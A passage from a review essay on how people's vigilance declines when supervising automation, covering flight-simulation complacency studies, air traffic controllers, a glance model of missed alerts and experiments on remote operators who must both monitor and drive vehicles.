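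A realistic, moving scene evidently isn't enough to prevent the decline, at least when hazards are hard to see and harmless events are frequent. Both parked-car experiments used a moving scene, and detection fell in both. Some researchers have argued that such scenes do protect people from the decline. James Szalma and colleagues reported in 2014 that detection held steady when observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional environment.

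### Two hours with four unmanned aircraft

Supervising several vehicles usually means switching between different small tasks, which could let attention recover. In a simulation designed to test this, 131 students supervised four unmanned aircraft for two hours. The aircraft flew their routes automatically while the students checked images, clicked on unidentified aircraft, watched status lights and answered occasional messages. The workload was deliberately light, with about two events a minute needing their attention.

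In the harder of the two image tasks, students decided whether to authorise a strike. Software had marked supposed enemy tanks in a photograph, and students had 20 seconds to check that none were friendly tanks, which looked only slightly different. In the easier task, they had 30 seconds to count green diamonds among other green shapes. The software recommended an answer each time. Its recommendations were correct 60% of the time for about half of the students and 86.7% of the time for the rest.

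The table shows how accuracy on the tank task changed compared with the first 15 minutes. The changes are in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Time | Software right 60% of the time | Software right 86.7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 min | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| 30–45 min | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 45–60 min | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| 60–75 min | −0.53 | −0.47 |
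| 75–90 min | −1.04 | −1.02 |
| 90–105 min | −1.99 | −0.37 |
| 105–120 min | +0.17 | +0.12 |

With the less reliable software, accuracy held steady for about 45 minutes, fell for an hour and then recovered completely. With the more reliable software, it dipped early, recovered, and fell again for a shorter time in the second hour. Performance at counting diamonds was erratic in the first hour but mostly returned to its starting level in the second. These declines were later and less regular than the usual laboratory decline.

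Some of the irregularity could come from the images. Each 15-minute block had only seven to nine of each kind, so a few difficult photographs could lower the block's average if most students saw them at the same time. That would naturally explain the early dip. It explains the long fall with the unreliable software less convincingly, especially as the students also left more images unopened after about 45 minutes.

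An unopened image is the closest thing in this simulation to a missed alert. Accuracy is a separate measure, because a student could notice an image promptly and still make the wrong decision about it. A company that logged only whether its operators responded would overlook those errors.

The recovery in the last 15 minutes is hard to explain if the students' attention had run out. They could see on a map that the aircraft were approaching the ends of their routes, and they may have tried harder because they expected to finish soon. Mackworth's telephone call had a similarly quick effect. The students rated their workload at only 32 to 40 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX. Their engagement dropped sharply, while their distress did not change significantly. This looks more like boredom than exhaustion, although the researchers suggest that even a light load might slowly use up attention over two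 hours.

Every student had the same mixture of tasks, so the simulation can't show whether the mixture delayed the decline. In an earlier experiment in 2005, Gunn and colleagues found that people detected fewer threat warnings as a simulated mission of about 32 minutes went on. In 2007, Parsons and colleagues let participants use a mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared. Acting on what they detect may keep people interested in a way that an unrelated task does not.

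### Professional air traffic controllers

All of the students were new to their task, so professionals might do better. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020), Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues studied Italian air traffic controllers (14 according to the methods section, 10 according to the abstract). The controllers spent 45 minutes supervising simulated arrivals and departures based on real traffic at Munich airport. Automation did nearly all of the work, and they were to intervene only if aircraft got too close to each other.

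The researchers calculated a vigilance index from brain activity, which they measured with electrodes on the scalp. The index fell significantly from the beginning to the end of the 45 minutes. It also fell in a second scenario, in which the system gave controllers more manual work whenever their measured vigilance was low.

The results contain no detection rates or reaction times for the controllers, so this isn't direct evidence that they missed more problems. To build the index, the researchers recorded each controller during a separate 15-minute run. They labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance", relying on earlier research and on two questions they had asked at the start to keep the controllers alert. The index therefore measures how closely brain activity resembles that recorded at the end of a dull 15-minute run. The labels assume that attention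 had declined by then, which may well be true.

Sebastiani and colleagues did measure performance in a separate laboratory test, in which 13 students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. The students responded significantly more slowly in the ninth minute than in the first. A similar brain index fell as responses slowed, but the correlation was −0.24, so the index accounted for about 6% of the variation in reaction time. Such small changes in students' brain activity and reaction time can't establish how many conflicts between aircraft a professional would miss.

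### What happens at work

Research on other occupations suggests that experience doesn't prevent the decline. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, summarise a recent review covering military work, healthcare, nuclear power, air traffic control and lifeguarding. It found that performance consistently got worse within 5 to 15 minutes. Lifeguards' performance could decline after as little as five minutes of continuous watching. Their experience, their working memory and the number of swimmers affected the decline, but none removed it.

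Sharpe and colleagues also report that the effect of time was often very large, with a partial eta squared above 0.70. This statistic runs from 0 to 1, and for detection in the follow-up driving experiment it was 0.15. Partial eta squared leaves out variation from other sources. When researchers test the same people repeatedly, it usually leaves out lasting differences in how well people monitor. A value of 0.70 can therefore mean that nearly everyone got slightly worse by a similar amount, so the high values don't support the researchers' interpretation that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance.

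Some of the other evidence they cite concerns fatigue and poor sleep. Radiologists were slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, and sailors who slept badly had more lapses of attention. Neither finding shows that performance falls during a single period of monitoring, because tired people may do badly from the start.

The decline may also be smaller in some jobs. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that experienced operators can compensate by using their knowledge of the system and its procedures. A nuclear operator who knows which readings are likely to change next doesn't have to watch them all equally closely. Breaks and interruptions might also explain why some workplaces show less of a decline than the laboratory, but that gives little reason to expect a smaller decline in a job where one person has to watch a screen continuously.

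Sharpe and colleagues expect similar trouble when people check the output of AI tools in radiology, hospital triage and intensive care, because the person no longer looks for problems directly and the tool is usually right. They infer this from earlier vigilance research, and they list studies of people overseeing AI-assisted diagnosis among the research still needed.

### Fatigue, distraction or a vigilance decrement?

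A supervisor at work may miss something because of fatigue, distraction, a vigilance decrement or a combination of these. Fatigue can produce a vigilance decrement, but it can also be present from the start. Distraction, in which attention goes to something else such as a phone, can happen at any time.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) divides fatigue further. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, as on an empty motorway with the automation on. Active fatigue builds up through sustained mental work. Sleep-related fatigue depends on how long a person has been awake and on the body clock. Chong and Baldwin treat the vigilance decrement as a common sign of fatigue, so the decrement and fatigue can't be fully separated. Still, a supervisor who has slept too little needs sleep, while one who is well rested but bored may recover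 after a short break or with something more interesting to do.

The decline can also lead to distraction. Chong and Baldwin describe drivers who have stopped monitoring attentively as likely to turn to other activities. One driver may pick up a phone after half an hour because watching has become unbearably dull, while another might have intended to watch a film from the moment the automation came on. Both would look the same in a photograph taken just before a crash. In the parked-car experiment, the drivers had no phones, so phone use can't explain why they missed more hazards later in the drive.

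A single missed hazard can't show that a driver's vigilance declined, because a decline is a drop in the detection rate over time, and one miss doesn't give a rate. Suppose a test driver has been supervising an automated car for 40 minutes when it fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the driver reacts too late. Investigators can check phone records and cabin video for distraction, and reconstruct how long the driver had slept and worked. Even if they find neither distraction nor lack of sleep, the driver might have missed the same pedestrian in the fifth minute, because it was dark or because the car had always braked before.

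Many incidents together could reveal a decline if investigators also knew how much monitoring had gone well. For example, 10 of 15 missed hazards might happen after the first half hour. The risk per hour would still be the same if two-thirds of all monitoring time also came after that point and hazards were equally common throughout. A company would need to record when each period of monitoring began and every hazard that occurred, including those its drivers handled without trouble. It could also insert harmless test alerts throughout a shift and compare the early and late miss rates, which would measure the decline without waiting for accidents.

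## Why do people miss automation failures when they have other work to do?

Many people who supervise automation also have other work to do, unlike the drivers who watched for badly parked cars. In flight simulations, people who had to fly as well as monitor missed many automation failures, while people who only monitored caught them easily. The usual explanation is that those who were also flying looked at the automated display too rarely. Researchers disagree about whether looking so rarely was a mistake.

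### A cockpit with three jobs

Much of this research uses a simplified cockpit on a computer screen, which *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail. In one window, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre. In another, they keep two fuel tanks at a set level by turning pumps on and off, and occasionally a pump stops working for a minute. A third window shows four engine gauges for temperature and pressure. Their pointers constantly wobble around the middle of the scale.

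When an engine malfunctions, one pointer starts wobbling around a different point. Normally the automation detects this, turns on a red light and corrects the fault within four seconds. When the automation fails, the red light stays off and a green "OK" light stays on. The participant then has to notice the pointer and press a key within ten seconds, after which the fault disappears.

This makes for a difficult alert. It is silent and brief, and the green light wrongly suggests that all is well.

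### Reliable automation and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments, over four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, which the 1992 report also covers, 24 adults did the tracking and fuel management by hand while the automation monitored the gauges. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the automation caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block, leaving two for the person to catch. For others, it caught 9 (56.25%) in every block, leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

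After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The variable group's detection rate soon exceeded 80% and stayed high, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the automation off without warning, so people had to detect all 16 malfunctions themselves. The constant group improved but still detected fewer than the variable group.

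The constant group's result looks more like lower detection throughout than a steeper decline. Detection in this group did not start high and then fall after 20 minutes as people came to trust the automation, which is the pattern a vigilance decrement would produce. The gap between the groups grew mainly because the variable group improved.

People did badly at detecting malfunctions only when they had other work and the automation's reliability was constant. The extra work alone can't explain this, because both groups detected most of the malfunctions during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. The automation alone can't explain it either, because when Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the automated gauges to monitor, detection was very efficient whether reliability was constant or variable.

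In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants monitored the gauges without automation, and the computer took over either the tracking or the fuel management for ten minutes at a time. During these periods, participants responded faster to malfunctions and detected slightly more of them, although the difference in detection just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit faded with practice. A control task that people have learned well may therefore interfere little with monitoring, as long as they still see the monitoring as their own job.

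In the main experiment, the researchers told people that the gauges would be automated and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel, though they also had to catch whatever the automation missed. These instructions probably lowered detection in every group, but they don't explain the difference between constant and variable reliability, because everyone received them.

An earlier study, by Thackray and Touchstone in 1989, had found little sign of the problem. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes how participants directed simulated air traffic for two hours with an automated aid that failed twice. They responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman's team thought that the session had been too short and that a single task had left people with plenty of attention for the aid. Two hours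 can hardly have been too short, since the team's own participants did badly within 20 minutes, so the single task is the better explanation.

The automation's level of reliability seemed to matter less than whether that level changed. When reliability was constant, people with seven failures to catch every ten minutes did no better than people with two, which surprised the researchers. That finding comes from very small groups, probably about six people each. A 1997 replication compared only constant high reliability with variable reliability. People were again worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant, even with the gauges moved to the centre of the screen. The replication didn't include constant low reliability, so it couldn't confirm that seven failures are as easy to miss as two.

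A low detection rate also doesn't show which arrangement leaves the most faults uncorrected. With variable reliability, the automation left an average of 4.5 malfunctions for the person to catch every ten minutes. A person who caught 80% of those would miss about one. With constant high reliability it left only two, so a person who caught half would also miss one. Parasuraman and colleagues found that person and computer together corrected more malfunctions in the variable condition, especially after the automation shut down. Still, it would be odd to make automation worse just to keep people attentive. In a later experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*) improved monitoring less drastically, by temporarily handing the automated task back to the person.

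### When the automation fails only once

Two failures every ten minutes is still far more than most real supervisors see. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to working conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once. Conditions ranged from a simple monitoring task alone to monitoring the engine gauges alongside tracking and fuel management. The researchers compared how well people detected a failure in the first ten minutes with how well they detected one in the last ten.

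People were less likely to detect the failure if it came late, whether they had the full set of tasks or only the simple task. Competing work can't be the whole reason for late misses, since people with only the simple task had none.

This makes the 1996 experiment better evidence of a vigilance decrement than the 1993 one. But each session yields only one hit or miss, as in the driving studies with one critical event per drive, so the experiment is an imprecise test of whether extra work makes the decline steeper.

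### Complacency as a matter of where people look

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so failures go unnoticed. Older definitions describe a state of mind. In 1981, Earl Wiener, as quoted by Prinzel, called complacency "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". The coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents describes it as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state.

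Parasuraman's team initially relied on an idea of this kind, the psychologist Ellen Langer's "premature cognitive commitment". According to Langer, people form an impression of something when it doesn't seem to matter much, and fail to reconsider that impression when it later does matter. A participant who decides in the first few minutes that the automation works well enough may not revise that view if its performance never changes, whereas changing performance makes it harder to settle on a view. This would explain why participants missed more failures when reliability was constant than when it varied, and why constant low reliability could be as bad as constant high reliability.

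Later work shifted the emphasis from attitude to attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, gives attention the central role. On this view, a person with several tasks can look closely at only one window at a time, and each look at the gauges takes a moment away from the joystick. The circle drifts off centre as soon as the person neglects it, while the gauges are nearly always fine, so the person gradually learns to favour the circle. When monitoring is the only task, looking at the gauges takes no time away from anything else, which is why complacency disappears.

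People who look at the gauges less often can miss many malfunctions even if they are fully alert. A malfunction in the simulation lasts ten seconds. If someone glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises every fault they see, they catch all the faults by looking every ten seconds, half by looking every 20 seconds, and a quarter by looking every 40 seconds. Real detection would be lower, because it takes more than a glance to see that the centre of a wobbling pointer has moved.

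Someone who checks the automation every 40 seconds from the start will miss three-quarters of the faults in both the first ten minutes and the last ten. Their attention hasn't declined, so a rest wouldn't help much unless it changed how they divided their time.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. If the attention explanation is right, this makes sense, because people who practice with reliable automation mostly learn that they can leave the display alone.

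### When is it reasonable not to look?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling such behaviour complacent. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that using the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Nobody can look at everything, so even a perfect monitor with several jobs will miss some failures. A miss shows that the person wasn't looking at the right moment, or looked and didn't notice, but not that they should have been looking then.

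In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed at Detroit, killing more than 150 people, after the crew took off without extending the flaps and slats on the wings. They had not used the checklist that would have revealed this, and the take-off warning system failed to alert them. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. The crew clearly departed from a standard by skipping a required checklist, but most monitoring has no such standard. It isn't obvious, for example, how often a pilot should check a warning system that has always worked.

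A standard would have to take into account how many looks it takes to detect each failure. In the flight simulation, glancing at the gauges every ten seconds means 60 looks in ten minutes, and dividing 60 by the number of failures caught in that time gives the looks per detection.

| Failures left to the person | Looks per failure caught |
|---|---|
| 7 in 10 minutes | about 9 |
| 2 in 10 minutes | 30 |
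| 1 in 30 minutes | 180 |

If a missed failure does as much harm as 100 brief interruptions of the tracking task, regular looks are worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the third. If it does as much harm as 1,000 interruptions, they are worthwhile in all three. Under these assumptions, looking half as often halves both the looks and the failures caught, so the ratio between them stays the same. The best policy is therefore either to look every ten seconds or not to look at all, depending on how much a miss matters. The participants knew that they should concentrate on the other tasks, but they didn't know how many seconds of poor tracking would be as bad as one missed malfunction.

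Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, developed a standard for this flight simulation. Their model scores each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so researchers can compare what people did with the best they could have done. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if trust in the automation had been making them complacent.

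The result gives both sides some support. These participants fell short of the best strategy, so their misses didn't simply follow from a sensible choice. But people who are slowly working out how to divide their attention are not complacent in the ordinary sense. The conclusion could also change if misses were judged to be more or less serious.

The 1993 experiment provides a stronger argument against the idea that neglecting the gauges was rational. The variable group detected far more failures, yet its tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. If people can catch more failures without doing their other work worse, it is hard to argue that missing those failures is rational. However, the variable group may have worked harder, or its other tasks may have suffered too slightly for such a small experiment to detect. People with seven failures to catch every ten minutes also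 had much more reason to look than people with two, but apparently did no better, which is hard to explain if neglecting the gauges was rational.

The objection is more convincing outside the laboratory, where a failure may happen once in months. Looking away from such a system may be the right choice nearly every time, but disastrous when the system does fail. A company that wants its staff to keep checking anyway has to give them time for it and accept that their other work will get slower. Before calling an operator complacent, the company would also need to know how often the operator checked, which a record of missed alerts doesn't show.

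### Controlling the same system, or a different one

Steering can make a failure easier to notice if the person is steering the system that might fail, so it doesn't always interfere with monitoring.

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), 18 people either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally the cursor became harder to control because the stick began to affect mainly its acceleration instead of its speed. Participants squeezed a trigger when they noticed the change. Those in control detected it faster and more accurately than those who only watched.

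A person in control has more information than a person monitoring. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, point out that someone holding the stick can feel their own hand movements change as they adapt to the fault, while someone monitoring can only see the cursor. The person in control also knows how they meant the cursor to move, so an odd response stands out.

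Some of this advantage remained when people stopped controlling the system and only monitored it. After three days in control, participants were better monitors than people who were new to monitoring. Another group that monitored for the same three days showed no such benefit, so general familiarity with the equipment probably wasn't the reason. Practice at monitoring also did not make people better at detecting failures once they took control. An operator who has driven a vehicle by hand may therefore be better at noticing when its automation handles it badly.

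Adding a separate control task, by contrast, made people miss more failures. In the 1977 experiment, five student pilots sometimes had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand, and the researchers told them to give this task priority. On average, the share of failures they detected fell from about 69% to 58% when they were monitoring the main display, and from about 48% to 38% when they were controlling it. False alarms hardly changed, so the students probably became less sensitive to the failures. In *The Internal Model*, an earlier paper on the experiment with 18 people, Kessel and Wickens again found that a separate tracking task reduced detection. Making that task harder caused no clear further loss, so simply having a second thing to control may account for much of the drop.

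Being in control isn't always an advantage. In the 1977 study, five students did both jobs, and they detected fewer failures when in control than when monitoring, though they responded faster to those they did detect. When Kessel and Wickens later used separate groups, the monitors performed about as well as before, but the people in control did much better. Kessel and Wickens suspect that switching between the jobs had led the students to rely on what they saw, even when they could have learned more through their hands.

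Other experiments disagree in a similar way. Laurence Young found that monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change in how a system responded. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research, contrasts Kessel and Wickens's result with a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry. In that experiment, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft and detected failures better under automatic control. Wickens and Kessel note that the failures in Ephrath's work pushed the aircraft off its flight path but did not change how it handled. The feel of the controls was therefore less useful for detecting the failures, and flying by hand took attention away from the instruments.

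Manually driving one vehicle should make a remote operator somewhat more likely to notice steering or braking faults in that vehicle, if the controls convey them, but not faults in the other vehicles.

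## What happens to missed alerts when the monitor must also drive a vehicle remotely?

Sixteen people missed a quarter of the alerts when they only monitored four simulated vehicles, and about half when they also had to drive. They responded to the alerts they noticed at almost the same speed in both cases. These results come from the first of three experiments by Kalamkar and colleagues, the only one in which participants drove.

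### Twice as many missed alerts

All the participants had a driving licence and were 25 years old on average, but none had trained or worked as a remote operator. They sat at a replica of Valeo's control station. The map hung more than a metre above eye level, and six participants complained that looking up at it strained their necks.

Each participant completed four 15-minute runs. In two they only monitored, and in the other two they also drove. They did each version once at the physical station and once in a virtual-reality headset that showed the same screens in the same places.

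A change appeared on one of the screens every 20 to 30 seconds, and never two at once. Of the 36 changes in each run, 18 needed a response. Participants had to say "map" if a street on the vehicle's route turned red to show heavy traffic, but ignore red streets elsewhere on the map. They had to say "camera" if a camera picture froze, but not if it only became jerky. Half of the participants found the camera alerts the hardest, and one said they didn't know how long to watch before deciding. These alerts, like the battery ones, lasted 5 seconds, and participants had 7 seconds to respond.

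In the driving task, participants steered a simulated car through a town, following a line of floating spheres. The researchers asked them to drive as fast and as accurately as they could while obeying speed limits and traffic lights and avoiding obstacles such as traffic cones. Participants chose how to divide their attention between driving and monitoring.

| | Monitoring only | Monitoring and driving | p-value |
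|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts missed | 25.0% | 51.7% | below 0.001 |
| Average reaction time | 3.27 s | 3.46 s | 0.205 |
| Wrong responses, as a share of all alerts | 2.08% | 2.17% | 0.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 46.8 | 58.2 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if driving had no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

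On average, participants missed four or five of the 18 relevant alerts when they only monitored, and about nine when they also drove. The miss rate roughly doubled, rising by 26.7 percentage points. Kalamkar and colleagues describe this as about a quarter more missed alerts, referring to the percentage-point increase.

These averages combine the physical station and the headset, and participants missed more alerts in the headset whether or not they were driving. Based on the published figures, driving raised the miss rate from about 21% to 48% at the physical station and from about 29% to 55% in the headset. The physical-station figures are more relevant to a company that uses ordinary screens, although driving raised the miss rate by a similar amount in both settings.

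Wrong responses stayed at about 2%, or less than one per run. Driving evidently didn't make people call out answers carelessly.

Five participants said they were bored when they only monitored, and one reported almost falling asleep many times. According to the underload account, a more engaging task should help such people stay alert. Driving may well have kept them more alert, but participants couldn't look at the road and the alerts at the same time, and they lost far more detections than they gained.

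Six of the 16 participants felt unsafe when they drove and monitored at the same time, but seven preferred the combined job to monitoring alone. Operators' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which arrangement is safer.

The experiment can't show how much monitoring harmed the driving, because nobody drove without also monitoring. One participant reported driving very slowly in order to look at the alerts. Participants averaged about 3.4 km in 15 minutes, which is less than 14 km/h including stops at traffic lights. Doing both jobs may therefore have affected the driving in ways that the miss rate doesn't measure.

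### Did reactions become slower?

In a study by Kalamkar and colleagues, the average reaction time rose from 3.27 to 3.46 seconds when the two jobs were combined, an increase of about 6% that was not significant. These results don't support the statement in their introduction that combining the jobs made reaction times about a quarter longer. The accepted conference manuscript contains the same statement, so the claim was still there after peer review.

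The 95% confidence interval for the change in reaction time, calculated from the published test result, runs from about 0.1 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower. A 25% increase would be 0.8 seconds, well outside that range. But a slowing of 10% or even 15% fits the data, so the results don't prove that driving leaves reaction times unchanged.

The phrase "reaction times" in this claim may be a mistake for "workload", which rose by 24% on the NASA-TLX.

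Some of the standard deviations, which measure how much participants differed, also look wrong. Those for wrong responses are identical to those for reaction times, to three decimal places. Those for the miss rates with and without driving are only about 3 percentage points. Each participant had 36 relevant alerts in each job, so chance alone should have spread their miss rates by about 7 points. The miss-rate figures are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average. If so, the real spread was about 13 points, and some people coped with the combined job much better than others. These slips don't cast doubt on the doubling of the miss rate, which is far too large to be likely due to chance.

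### How misses can double while reaction times barely change

People who were too busy to notice half of the alerts still responded to the rest almost as fast as before. A simple model illustrates how this can happen, though it is not fitted to the participants' behaviour.

Suppose an operator repeatedly looks at the road for L seconds, then glances at the monitoring screens for g seconds. Alerts start at random moments and stay visible for T seconds. The operator notices any alert visible during a glance.

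The operator misses an alert only if it starts and ends during a single look at the road. For that to happen, it has to start in the first L − T seconds of the look. The full cycle lasts L + g seconds, so if L is at least as long as T:

miss rate = (L − T) / (L + g)

The operator catches every alert that starts in the other T + g seconds of the cycle. An alert that starts during a glance, which lasts g seconds, involves no wait. One that starts in the last T seconds before a glance involves a wait of between zero and T seconds, or T/2 on average. Taking both groups together, the average wait for a detected alert is:

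mean wait = T² / [2(T + g)]

L doesn't appear in this formula, so the average wait is the same however long the operator looks at the road. Alerts disappear after T seconds, so any that would have waited longer count as misses and aren't included in the average.

The table applies the model to 5-second alerts and 1-second glances. The last column is for alerts that would stay on the screen until the operator saw them. None would be missed, and the average wait would be L² / [2(L + g)].

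| Time looking at the road between glances | 5-second alerts missed | Average wait for those detected | Average wait if alerts stay until seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 25% | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| 9 s | 40% | 2.1 s | 4.1 s |
| 11.4 s | 52% | 2.1 s | 5.2 s |
| 19 s | 70% | 2.1 s | 9.0 s |

If the operator looks at the road for 11.4 seconds at a time instead of 7, misses rise from 25% to about 52%, much as they did in the experiment. The average wait stays at about 2.1 seconds. Measured reaction times were a little over a second longer, which is a plausible time for recognising an alert and saying a word.

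Looking away for longer causes people to miss brief alerts and notice longer-lasting ones late. Comparing experiments on second tasks therefore requires knowing which kind of alert each one used.

The participants certainly checked their screens less regularly than the imaginary operator. They had three screens, so even when they weren't driving, they could miss an alert on one while looking at another. A one-second glance may also be too short to tell a frozen picture from a jerky one.

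The same results could also occur if people ignored the screens completely for part of the run and monitored normally for the rest. They would miss more alerts without responding more slowly. One participant reported looking for alerts only at red traffic lights. If people miss 25% of alerts while monitoring and all of them while not monitoring, ignoring the screens for 36% of the time would raise their overall miss rate to 51.7%. Eye tracking could distinguish this pattern from frequent but widely spaced glances, but Kalamkar and colleagues didn't include it among their measures in this experiment.

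How a company can improve the combined job depends on how often operators check for alerts while driving. Operators who glance at the alert screen too rarely might catch more alerts if each one stayed up longer. Those who don't look up from driving until the next red light would need alerts to last for a minute or more, and a serious problem may need a response sooner.

### Would a working operator miss as many?

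The alerts in the experiment were silent, but software could easily detect many of them, such as a low battery or a frozen picture, and sound an alarm. Kalamkar and colleagues meant the alerts to stand in for problems that still need a person's judgement, such as a vehicle heading for something it hasn't recognised. An operator could find such problems harder to spot than a battery symbol, so the measured miss rates may be too low for them. The rates may also be too high for problems that trigger an alarm.

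Real teleoperation is also harder than the driving in the experiment. The simulated roads had no pedestrians or other traffic, and the video reached the driver with almost no delay. A remote driver on a busy street would probably have less time to look at other screens. Relevant alerts came 72 times an hour, far more often than serious problems should occur in a working fleet, and people generally find rare signals harder to detect.

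But the participants were beginners who risked nothing by missing an alert. Trained operators might learn when they can safely look away from the road, or which screens to check first. The experiment can't show how much training would help, because participants practiced for at most five minutes.

Participants in the combined job drove for the whole 15 minutes, whereas a real operator might take over for a minute or two to get a vehicle out of trouble. If an operator drives for 10% of a shift and the experimental miss rates apply, the overall miss rate is about 28%, slightly above the 25% for monitoring alone. But while driving, the operator would still miss half of the alerts from the other vehicles. Alerts are also most likely during those minutes if, for example, a road closure or heavy rain causes trouble for several vehicles at once.

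Kalamkar and colleagues published no miss rates for separate parts of a run, but driving probably caused at least some of the extra misses from the start. If driving had made no difference at first and its effect had then grown steadily, the gap would have to reach about 53 percentage points by the end of the run to average 26.7. If people who only monitored missed a steady 25% of alerts, those who also drove would have been missing 78% after 15 minutes. Such a steep decline is possible, but drivers watching the road could easily miss alerts in the first minute too.

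The existing data are probably sufficient to answer the question for these 15 minutes. Each job involved 576 relevant alerts across all participants and both displays. Dividing the runs into five-minute periods would leave about 192 alerts per job in each period, enough to distinguish a large early loss from a gradual one.

Kalamkar and colleagues strongly recommend against having one operator monitor and drive remotely at the same time, though they acknowledge that this would save money and that current industrial systems support it. They suggest letting operators switch between the two tasks when several are on duty, which could also make monitoring less monotonous.

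The advice not to combine the jobs follows from the results, at least where alerts are silent and brief. It is less certain that the suggested replacement would be safe, because the experiment didn't include two people sharing the work. Participants at the physical station missed about one alert in five even without driving, so removing the driving task would reduce misses but wouldn't make those participants reliable monitors.

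### A remote driver with a tablet

In *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (Li and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Newcastle University tested remote drivers with a real 40-tonne electric truck that drove itself between a Nissan factory and a supplier in north-east England. They compared what happened when the remote drivers watched the truck's progress continuously on their monitors and when they read from a hand-held tablet as it drove. A safety driver was on board throughout.

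At certain points, the remote driver received a request to make a "go" or "no go" decision or to take over the driving. Drivers who had been watching took 2.9 seconds on average to make their first movement or say something after a request, while those who had been reading took 8.2 seconds. Those who had been reading also took longer to make a decision or start driving, at 10.3 seconds compared with 6.1.

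Both measurements start at the same moment, so the time to a decision includes the time to the first movement, and it would be wrong to add these delays together. If the averages cover the same requests, drivers who had been reading needed another 2.1 seconds to decide after first reacting, compared with 3.2 seconds for those who had been watching, so the entire delay came before the first movement.

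Li and colleagues suggest that the readers took longer to assess the situation because they were less aware of it. They also note that the readers had to put the tablet down before they could act. Putting down the tablet and looking up would explain the timing better than slow assessment would, although drivers may have begun to assess the scene while putting the tablet down.

The truck's requests didn't disappear after five seconds, so inattentive drivers responded late instead of missing them, as the glance model predicts. The model can't predict how late they would respond, because the workstation also used sounds, which drivers can hear while looking at a tablet.

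Driving a second vehicle also differs from reading, because the driver has to stop it safely before attending to a request, while a reader can stop at any word without harm. A remote driver with a second truck could therefore take much longer than 8 seconds to respond. But the driver would have no tablet to put down, which could save time, so the experiment doesn't establish even a minimum delay.

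Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) calls the delay a significant safety risk. But this truck stopped before a remote driver took over, so an extra five seconds would mainly hold up the delivery and any traffic behind it. Phil Blythe, one of the researchers, says on the same page that he expects one remote driver to oversee several driverless freight vehicles.

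People inside automated cars have lost much less time to a second task. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), drivers took 0.74 seconds to respond to a request to take back control when they had no other task, and 1.03 seconds when they were reading. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021), a task that occupied both eyes and hands raised the average response time from 0.82 to 1.59 seconds at 30 km/h. The second task therefore added less than 0.8 seconds in both studies. The Newcastle drivers may have felt less urgency because their truck was stationary and they were far away from it. The researchers also may not have timed exactly the same response in each case, so working remotely may not explain the whole difference.

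Li and colleagues report averages but not the number of drivers or a significance test for the delays. They acknowledge that few trained remote drivers were available and that a larger group would allow a better statistical analysis. The 5.3-second delay is therefore a rough estimate from one workstation and one kind of distraction.

The drivers also wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded how long they looked at each spot. While monitoring, they looked at several displays but concentrated on the road ahead. They looked at each spot for longer when they drove the truck remotely. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign of higher mental workload, which would fit the higher NASA-TLX ratings in Kalamkar and colleagues' experiment. Whatever the driver's workload, longer looks at the road also leave less time to look at anything else. If remote drivers behave like this when they are responsible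 for other vehicles, they will probably miss brief alerts on the other screens.

### A second task that leaves the eyes free

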